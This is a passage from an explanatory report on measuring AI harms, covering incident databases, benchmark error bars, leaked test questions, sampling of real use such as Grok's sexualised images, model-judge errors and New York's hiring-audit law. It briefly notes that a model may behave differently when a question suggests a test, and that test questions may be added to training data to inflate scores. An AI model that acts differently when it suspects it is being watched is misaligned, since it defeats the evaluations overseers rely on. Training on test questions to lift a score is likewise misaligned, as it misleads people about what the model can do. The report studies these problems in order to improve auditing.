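They conclude that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate the harms that reports most often document for children. The counts support this, with two qualifications. First, a journalist can see that pupils passed round fake nudes but usually cannot see a fault in a model's training, so press reports will tend to over-represent failures outside the model. The rule of coding the mechanism closest to the harm may have the same effect. Second, the coding scheme has no field for benchmark results, so despite its title, the study does not establish that the systems involved had passed any benchmarks.

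### What the agreement figures allow

A count of labeled incidents means little if two people cannot agree on the labels. Jiao and colleagues therefore compared the labels that their two coders had independently given to a random sample of 150 incidents, before the coders discussed their differences.

Jiao and colleagues measured coders' agreement on harm categories and failure modes with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, so coders disagreed on failure modes about a third as much as expected by chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The score for failure modes is at the bottom of the tentative range, and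 Jiao and colleagues call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional.

Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 for the yes-or-no worst-case flags. If each coder had flagged half the incidents, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean they actually agreed on 79%. With about one incident in five in dispute, the flags can help a researcher choose which cases to reread, but a total of flagged incidents would not be very reliable.

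These figures support some comparisons in the study better than others. Harms to dignity and psychological harms are each about three times as common as the next category, a gap that moderate miscoding would not close. The order of these two is less certain. Among failure modes, the counts for malicious use (228) and governance failures (227) are too close to rank.

The counts for families of failure are probably more reliable than those for individual modes. The coders had most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of rules and governance, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single family, so confusing the two modes would not change the family totals of 779 and 297. However, Jiao and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for the families.

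The coders later settled their differences by discussion and gave every incident a final label, but those labels could still be wrong, and a different pair of coders might have chosen others. Even high agreement would not have shown that the labels were correct, because two careful people who read the same incomplete news story will both miss what it leaves out.

### Selective reporting and missing denominators

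Mengesha and colleagues list the steps a harm must pass through before it enters a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Losses multiply across these six steps, so if half the cases survived each one, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

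Editors' choices also make the record uneven. The 148 incidents added to the AIID between May and July 2026 included many from Kosovo. In his *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton explained that reports of manipulated videos around an election there had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. He warned readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country.

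His search also partly corrects for selective reporting, because it recovered cases the international press had ignored. An auditor can likewise search the files of housing charities or law centres. Comparing two periods is safer than comparing two uses, provided the biases stay the same, because they then largely cancel out. Where separate lists of cases overlap, statisticians can estimate how many cases every list missed.

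More complete reporting would still not give a rate of harm, because incident collections do not record how often people use a system without harm. Suppose the company in the four-use example receives 50 credible reports of harm from customer service in a month and five from the screening of job applicants. Customer service would still have the lower rate of reported harm if it were used more than ten times as often.

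| | Customer service | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 50 | 5 |
| Conversations | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 conversations | 5.6 | 100 |
| Harms per 100,000 if half of harmed shoppers and 1% of harmed applicants report | 11 | 10,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 if 1% of harmed shoppers and half of harmed applicants report | 556 | 200 |

Screening has 18 times as many reports per conversation as customer service, but people in the two uses may not be equally likely to report harm. Customer service would be the riskier use per conversation only if harmed applicants were more than 18 times as likely to report as harmed shoppers. That seems improbable when applicants may not know that the assistant was involved, so an auditor could reasonably investigate screening first. This judgment depends on the number of conversations and on an assumption about who reports,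 and the figures 50 and 5 alone do not support it. None of these rates reflects how much worse it is to lose a job than a refund.

To account for unreported incidents, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating a range for the true difference in harm, which widens as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. It also advises auditors to get their denominators from the organisations that deploy the systems, including logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught in time. Near-miss reporting is much less standardised in healthcare AI than in aviation, which has a mature confidential system for it.

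When the operators' records are unavailable, researchers can sometimes estimate a rough rate of harm from publicly available figures. Mengesha and colleagues state the question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. They estimate that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

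These estimates are fragile. They apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every major chatbot, and when Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough errors in each number, they found only a 59% probability that use rose while the rate fell. A bad response is also only a hazard, and most of these conversations may have led to no injury. Still, the estimates show why a rise in news stories alone cannot establish that chatbots have become more dangerous per conversation.

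### Uncertain causes and harms that victims cannot see

Claiming that a system caused a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. This makes causation hard to establish in lawsuits over chatbots and users in crisis, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is unclear even when the algorithm entered the process. The consequences for families, including children taken into foster care, also have no obvious end date.

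Paeth and colleagues reply that people in aviation and cybersecurity record incidents despite similar uncertainty. They favour stating the uncertainty in the record. One classification scheme used with the AIID marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so researchers can count only the known causes, or change a cause from "potential" to "known" when new evidence appears.

Better investigation can also reduce the doubt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to a draft EU code of practice that would commit developers of the most powerful models to reconstructing the chain of events behind a serious incident and analysing its root cause. But the analysis would go to the authorities, so outside auditors might never read it.

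Harms that victims cannot see are harder to deal with because there is no report to investigate. An AIID entry from January 2026 records an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. An applicant who receives a standard rejection has no reason to suspect that they were scored, or that the score was wrong. Some harms are visible only to an organisation. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how independent Turkish news outlets lost 60–80% of their search traffic after Google changed its search algorithms in 2024. The outlets could see the fall in their own figures, but readers do not notice that an article is missing from their search results.

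More interviews will not uncover harms that the people interviewed do not know about. An auditor has to look for these harms in the system's decisions, for instance by running an audit study with matched job applications or by comparing how often an employer rejects equally qualified people from different groups. These comparisons can show that a group was treated worse even if none of its members knew, but they may not identify who would otherwise have got the job.

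### What one well-documented case can establish

A single case can prove that a failure is possible. If a company states that its debt assistant never gives a wrong court deadline, one authentic log of a wrong deadline disproves the claim, no matter how many correct answers the assistant gives. The evidence needs checking because screenshots are easy to fake and AIID entries record allegations.

A sufficiently detailed case can also show how the failure happens. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Official investigators had published unusually detailed reports, which allowed Macrae to identify 24 sources of risk from that one event, including organisational and cultural problems as well as technical ones. The Japanese city's notice about its bus gives much less detail. The bus swerved left to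 avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. No one was injured, and the cause is still under investigation. The notice proves such a crash can happen, but an engineer could not yet use it to decide what to change.

A case can also show how much a person lost. For the woman who missed her court deadline, an assessor can add up the judgment against her, the fee to challenge it and the working days she lost, and can find out whether she kept her home. Another person might have lost more or less from the same wrong answer, so her losses are not an average. But they show how severe the harm can be, which the percentage of wrong answers would not.

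A company can't tell from any of this how often the failure occurs, but it doesn't always need to know. If an instruction to keep answers short makes the assistant leave out a vital condition, the company can change the instruction after one case. It would need a rate to decide between two expensive repairs, or to check whether the change worked. The company also can't infer that the assistant is safe from a lack of complaints. The screening service could go a year without one because no applicant knew that the assistant had read their application.

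## What does a benchmark score say about a deployed model?

A company that wants to know how often its debt assistant gets a court deadline wrong can write a benchmark of several hundred questions about court claims and count the mistakes. Unlike incident records, the results show the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

To produce a score, evaluators send each question to the model, mark the answers and average the marks. They decide how to word the instructions, how many times to ask each question, and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but longer answers need a person or a model judge, an AI model that marks another system's outputs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to check a judge's marks against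 human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so a score for one provider's version may not hold for another's.

### These questions and questions like them

Suppose the assistant answers 450 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 90%. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes two things this score could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on the benchmark's questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all possible questions similar to them. An auditor usually wants the second, because few debtors will type a question exactly as the benchmark words it.

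The best estimate of both is 90%, but the uncertainty differs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Another draw might have been easier or harder. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary from draw to draw. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

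Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 2.6 points, so the interval for generalized accuracy runs from 87.4% to 92.6%.

If a model's benchmark accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, its failure rate could be anywhere from 7.4% to 12.6%. The higher rate would mean 70% more wrong answers than the lower one, so the score is less precise than it looks. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

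The formula also breaks down when the model makes no mistakes. With 500 correct answers out of 500, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still fail. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, which here is 0.6%. In a service that handles 60,000 debt conversations a month, that rate would mean 360 failures.

Related questions add more uncertainty. Suppose the company wrote its 500 questions about 50 invented households, with ten questions on each. An assistant that misreads a household's situation will probably get several of its ten questions wrong. In the extreme case, the assistant gets all ten right or all ten wrong for every household, so the company has only 50 independent results and the margin of error grows to 8.3 points. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage,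 tripled once he allowed for the grouping.

### Differences between questions and inconsistency on one question

Two assistants can both score 90% on a 500-question benchmark and fail in different ways. One might always get the same 50 questions wrong, while the other gets each question wrong one time in ten. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for these two extremes.

| | Same 50 questions always wrong | Any question wrong one time in ten |
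|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one try per question | 0 | 2.6 |
| Generalized accuracy, one try per question | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Benchmark accuracy, ten tries per question | 0 | 0.8 |
| Generalized accuracy, ten tries per question | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Asking a model each benchmark question more times reduces only the uncertainty in its score that comes from inconsistent answers. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it. With one try per question, evaluators cannot tell whether the model's answers vary between tries or it gets the same questions right every time.

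The difference also affects repairs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that engineers can work on a fixed set of failures but have no obvious target when different tasks fail on each run. It reports tests of 14 models, each run five times per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

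Most real systems fall between the two extremes. To separate the two kinds of variation, Keller and colleagues use a *generalized linear mixed model*, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the answers. The further the ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer the chance of a correct answer gets to 100%. The method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so it also estimates how widely difficulty varies among questions nobody has asked yet. Repeated tries at one question show how inconsistent a model is when the difficulty stays the same.

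Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and simpler methods gave similar scores, but the mixed model gave the narrowest margins of error for generalized accuracy. The simple formula was valid for generalized accuracy but overstated the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a particular set of questions even when there is no good evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

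The same average score can hide different patterns of results. In an example from NIST's summary of the report, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about simple tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions. An engineer could therefore learn more from rereading the failed table questions than from rereading the failed logic questions.

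On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for the models. A debt adviser's sense of which questions are tricky may likewise be a poor guide to where an assistant will fail.

Mixed models require more assumptions than the simple formula, though evaluators can check some of them. An auditor with one assistant and one benchmark may only need to ask each question several times, average the marks for each question, and calculate the standard error from those averages, as Miller recommends.

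### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, tests how consistently models answer correctly. The researchers gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran every task six times per model, then calculated the chance that a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

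The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which fails a whole group of 16 answers if any one is wrong, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figures are higher because the errors were concentrated on certain tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six tries, and half from tasks it sometimes got right.

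The stricter measure also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. Refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures, explain a small part of this. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. An auditor of a debt service should probably count refusals separately, because people may phone an adviser after a refusal but have no reason to after getting a wrong deadline.

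The reasoning setting also affected some scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the strict measure at its highest setting and 74.3% at a low one, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both. More reasoning generally costs more, so a company might choose a model for its published score and then run it at a cheaper, less reliable setting.

If an assistant gives the wrong court deadline 2% of the time, an auditor who asks once will almost certainly get the right answer. If the errors are random, the auditor needs to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if the assistant fails only when a person mentions two court letters in the same message, repeating a question about one letter will never reveal the failure. The auditor therefore needs to vary the wording as well as repeat the question.

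*Humanity's First Exam* includes only tasks that at least one model in Kelly and colleagues' trial panel had failed, so its scores should not be read as everyday failure rates. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, a problem that matters little for an assistant that handles only text. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure.

### From similar questions to what users ask

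Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. Real users may ask different questions, and the standard error does not account for that difference.

Suppose 400 of the 500 benchmark questions are plain, such as "What is a default judgment?", and the other 100 describe a muddled situation with several debts and a missing letter. The assistant gets 95% of the plain questions right and 70% of the muddled ones, which gives the overall score of 90%. If 70% of real questions are muddled, the assistant will answer only 77.5% of them correctly, far below the interval of 87.4% to 92.6%. A benchmark of 50,000 questions in the original mix would shrink the margin to about 0.3 points, but the interval would still be centred near 90% instead of 77.5%.

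The mix of questions can also distort a comparison between models. A rival assistant that gets 95% of plain questions and 85% of muddled ones right would score 93% on the benchmark, a lead of three points. In real use, it would lead by more than ten points. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes the general problem that two models may look nearly tied on a benchmark full of easy questions, yet differ clearly on the harder ones that matter to the evaluator.

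Several comparisons of benchmarks with real questions suggest that such mismatches are common. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, while real users wanted broader knowledge they could apply. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) studied a system that finds documents to answer questions. Questions generated by software were detailed and spread across the whole collection, but real users typed short phrases, mostly about immediate tasks such as checking an exam deadline. A method that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones.

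Tests for dangerous answers can resemble ordinary use even less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot conversations. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real messages. Some difference is unsurprising because most people do not ask chatbots for harmful help. The benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of attacks to check them against. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conversations, unless the auditor can justify the connection.

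The company can reweight the benchmark to match the mix of questions its users ask, but this requires a sample of real use and cannot make up for types of question that the benchmark leaves out.

Evaluators may ask the right questions but test the wrong system. Kelly and colleagues tested models without standing instructions or tools, which makes sense for comparing models. But a test of the bare model would not show whether the 80-word limit makes the debt assistant leave out the court form, so an auditor should run the benchmark on the deployed system, with the settings that users get. NAAIMES warns that even then, a model may behave differently if something in the question suggests a test.

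### Leaked questions and withheld tests

A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Benchmark questions may enter the training data directly, or through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Developers can search for exact copies, but reworded versions are harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that training on reworded versions of some test questions could raise a model's score on the rest of the benchmark but mostly did not raise its scores on related benchmarks.

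The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how leakage can ruin a widely used test. Its 500 problems come from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

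The marking was faulty as well. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Leaked answers push scores up and faulty marking can push them down, so nobody can tell from the score alone how far off it is. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

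One response to leakage is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 tasks and withheld the rest. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a larger programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can give NIST unpublished data and a task that uses it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment so that the test data cannot enter any training set. NIST plans to publish the results with measures of uncertainty.

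The programme is still small. The first three tests in NIST's *AITE Overview* all use images, with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on public safety events. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting models to perform similarly on new data and tasks. The programme is open to data from other fields, so a debt charity could in principle offer its own test data, but NIST is accepting very few additional tests in the first phase.

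Keeping a benchmark secret protects it from leakage but also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems and tests. An auditor who relies on a withheld benchmark has to trust its owner to find such faults, and cannot judge whether the questions resemble what users ask. For a debt service, a private set of questions that independent advisers can inspect under a confidentiality agreement may be better.

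### What benchmarks do well

Despite these limits, benchmarks provide information that complaint files and interviews cannot. They are especially good for comparisons, because evaluators can ask exactly the same questions of two systems, or of one system before and after a change.

Suppose the company removes the 80-word limit and the assistant's score rises from 84% to 90% on the same 500 questions. Comparing only the two totals gives a margin of error of about 4.2 points on the six-point improvement. If 40 answers changed from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, comparing the answers question by question reduces the margin to 2.7 points. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions. The company should also read the ten answers that got worse, since one of them might concern a court deadline.

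A two-point gap between models on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing test results. Comparing many models needs more care, because the more pairs evaluators compare, the more likely they are to find a difference that is only chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models, or 15 pairs, on 1,497 exam questions. Five pairs appeared to differ under the usual test, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Buyers should be wary of rankings based on small gaps.

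Once evaluators have written a benchmark's questions and checked its marking, they can also rerun it with little extra work whenever a developer updates the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every aim. NAAIMES makes a similar case for their scale and consistency, but warns that automatic marking can draw evaluators towards measuring what a computer can easily score. A test chosen this way may not measure what harms people.

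Evaluators can also test rare uses as thoroughly as they like. Screening job applicants makes up only 0.5% of the company's conversations, but the company can still write 500 test questions about screening and 500 about refunds.

Most importantly, evaluators can run a benchmark before anyone relies on the system. A debt adviser who spends a week writing questions about court claims could find that the assistant fails to mention a required form. Fixing that error before launch would only cause a delay. Otherwise, the first sign of the problem might be a judgment against someone who followed the assistant's advice.

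## How is behaviour measured on sampled and simulated use?

Once people are using the assistant, an auditor can draw real conversations at random from the logs and count how often the assistant fails, rather than guess what people will ask. If the auditor can't access the logs, or they contain too few relevant cases, the auditor can send the assistant pairs of messages that differ in one trait, such as the writer's dialect, or use software to simulate users. The auditor can monitor the assistant by repeating any of these tests on a schedule.

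### Random samples of real use

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The sample therefore has roughly the same mix of uses and wordings as the service, whereas a benchmark may not. Someone still has to decide which conversations to include. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that an audit may cover only reasonable use of a system, and that people can disagree about what is reasonable. They also note that auditors of large systems will need software to filter out the rest. This software will misclassify some conversations.

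Companies hold the logs, so outsiders can usually sample only what a system publishes. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is unusual in that it posts images on the social network X at users' request. Around New Year 2026, many of those images were sexual. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, collected a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January.

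CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of them as sexualised images of children. It then multiplied each share by the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, which gave 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced this calculation.

With a sample of 20,000 images, the 65% has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so its margin is proportionally much wider. The 95% interval around the estimate of 23,338 runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, so the last three digits are not meaningful. Even the low end of that interval is too high for such images to have been a few accidents.

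Labelling mistakes could matter more than sampling error. CCDH used AI to help classify the images. If a classifier wrongly marked one image in 400 as a sexualised image of a child, and nobody checked its labels, it would produce about 50 false cases in a sample of 20,000, or half of the 101. The same mistakes would hardly change the 65%. Checking 101 images by hand is quick, and any auditor who publishes a figure for something this rare and serious should do it. The New York Times, which ran two AI models over 525,000 Grok images from the first week of January, had people review a selection of the results.

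The rate also depends on the definition. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 Grok images. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% and someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model, in 2%. The 2% figure is four times CCDH's share for children, but the figures are compatible because AI Forensics counted young-looking people in any image, while CCDH counted only sexualised images.

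A sample can represent only the collection it came from. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued "undressing" pictures of real people. Repeating the study after that date on X alone might have suggested that the problem was almost gone. The estimate counts images, so it does not establish how many real people they depicted or what happened to those people afterwards.

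### Rare failures in a large service

Sexualised images were so common on Grok that a sample of 100 would have revealed them. Most harmful failures are much rarer. Suppose the assistant in the four-use example fails harmfully at the following rates.

| Use | Conversations a month | Assumed rate of harmful failure | Harmful failures a month | Expected number in a random sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
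| Customer service | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 0.09 |
| Debt advice | 60,000 | 0.5% | 300 | 0.30 |
| Health questions | 35,000 | 1% | 350 | 0.35 |
| Screening job applicants | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 0.10 |
| All uses | 1,000,000 | 0.084% | 840 | 0.84 |

If each failure affects one person or household, the assistant harms 840 people or households a month. Yet an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 43% chance, (1 − 0.00084)^1,000, of drawing a sample that contains no failure.

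Finding no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. The 3/n rule of thumb from benchmark testing gives an upper limit on the failure rate here too. The limit is the failure rate p at which a sample of n conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. This means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and when p is small, it is close to 3/n. For 1,000 conversations, the upper limit is 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful failures a month. The auditor can truthfully report finding no failures in 1,000 conversations, but should report the 0.3% limit beside it.

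The auditor would need to sample about 3,600 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and about 73,000 to estimate the overall failure rate to within a quarter of its true value. Even a sample of 73,000 would contain only about 365 screening conversations, with seven failures among them.

A stratified sample, which draws separately from each use, is more likely to find failures with the same effort. If the auditor reads 250 conversations from each of the four uses, the expected number of failures rises from 0.84 to nearly nine, and the chance of seeing none falls from 43% to about one in 7,000. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor multiplies each use's failure rate by its share of all conversations and adds the results. A single failure can distort this estimate. One failure among the 250 customer-service conversations would put that use's rate at 0.4% and raise the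 overall estimate by 0.36 percentage points, more than four times the true overall rate. The rates for the separate uses are more useful, and a harm assessment can help the auditor choose which uses to separate.

### Errors by the model judge

Reading 73,000 conversations would take people too long, so auditors often use a model as a judge. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Even a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity may not be accurate enough.

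Suppose the judge reads all 1,000,000 conversations. It flags 756 of the 840 real failures and 1% of the 999,160 harmless conversations, which adds 9,992 false alarms. The measured failure rate is then 1.07%, almost 13 times the true rate, and only 7% of the flagged conversations are real failures.

An auditor who knows both numbers can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

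The unrounded reported rate of 1.0748% gives (0.010748 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000748 / 0.89, or 0.084%.

The correction works perfectly here because the example assumes that the auditor knows the specificity exactly. In practice, the auditor estimates it from human-labelled conversations, and a small error in that estimate can make the result badly wrong. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the auditor entered 99%, the formula would give 0.20%, more than twice the real rate. If it were 99.1%, the formula would give a negative rate. To know a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, and auditors use a judge to avoid labelling that many by hand.

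For rare failures, it usually takes less work to have the judge flag possible failures and people check them. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 107. A person can read those in a day or two and would confirm about eight. This check removes the false alarms, so the auditor only has to correct for missed failures. Dividing the confirmed count by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 again gives a failure rate of about 0.084%. This assumes that the readers make no mistakes, and with only eight confirmed failures the estimate is still rough. The auditor also needs enough known failures to estimate the sensitivity. These are scarce, but complaint files and the harm assessment may supply some.

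### Comparing groups

An overall rate can hide worse treatment of one group, and finding a difference between groups takes far more data than finding a failure. Suppose the screening assistant fails 1% of the time for one group of applicants and 2% of the time for another. The number of conversations needed from each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

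Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The company needs about 2,300 conversations per group. Even if the groups are equal in size, that is nearly all of the 5,000 screening conversations in a month. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, collecting enough cases takes more than nine months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

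Auditors usually make several comparisons, such as by sex, age, ethnicity, disability and language, and then by combinations of these. If the assistant treats everyone alike and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests lowers this risk, but each comparison in the screening example then needs about 4,400 cases per group instead of 2,300. Auditors do better to choose in advance a few comparisons where there is reason to expect harm, and to treat any other difference as tentative until they have checked it on new data.

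A model judge can also produce a false difference between groups. If its specificity is 99% for messages in standard English and 98% for messages in another dialect, its results will show a gap of about one point between two groups that the assistant serves equally well. The auditor therefore has to check the judge's accuracy separately for each group.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires one kind of group comparison by law. Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to help choose candidates only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, they publish information about the audit, and they notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

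The central measure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

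Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it, though the employer might face a claim under other laws.

The ratio takes no account of sample size, so a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell how easily a low value could arise by luck. If two groups have 50 applicants each, and every applicant has a 40% chance of selection, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by luck in about a third of audits. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this almost never happens.

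Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In an earlier set of 13 audit reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 71% of reports with 30 ratios, roughly the average in the earlier set, would contain at least one low ratio. Both figures can therefore be accurate, and an employer could quote the second to make the tools look fairer.

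Missing information is a bigger problem than the choice of figure. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants the tool had evaluated. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each ratio. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio 1.2. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share could be 28%. The true share is probably closer to 28%, but an auditor cannot establish it from the published tables.

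Some audits had little to do with how employers used the tools. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that contains few of its own applicants, or none. It also permits invented test data when real data are too scarce, and sixteen per cent of the audit reports used test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so that audit could not show whether the tool discriminated.

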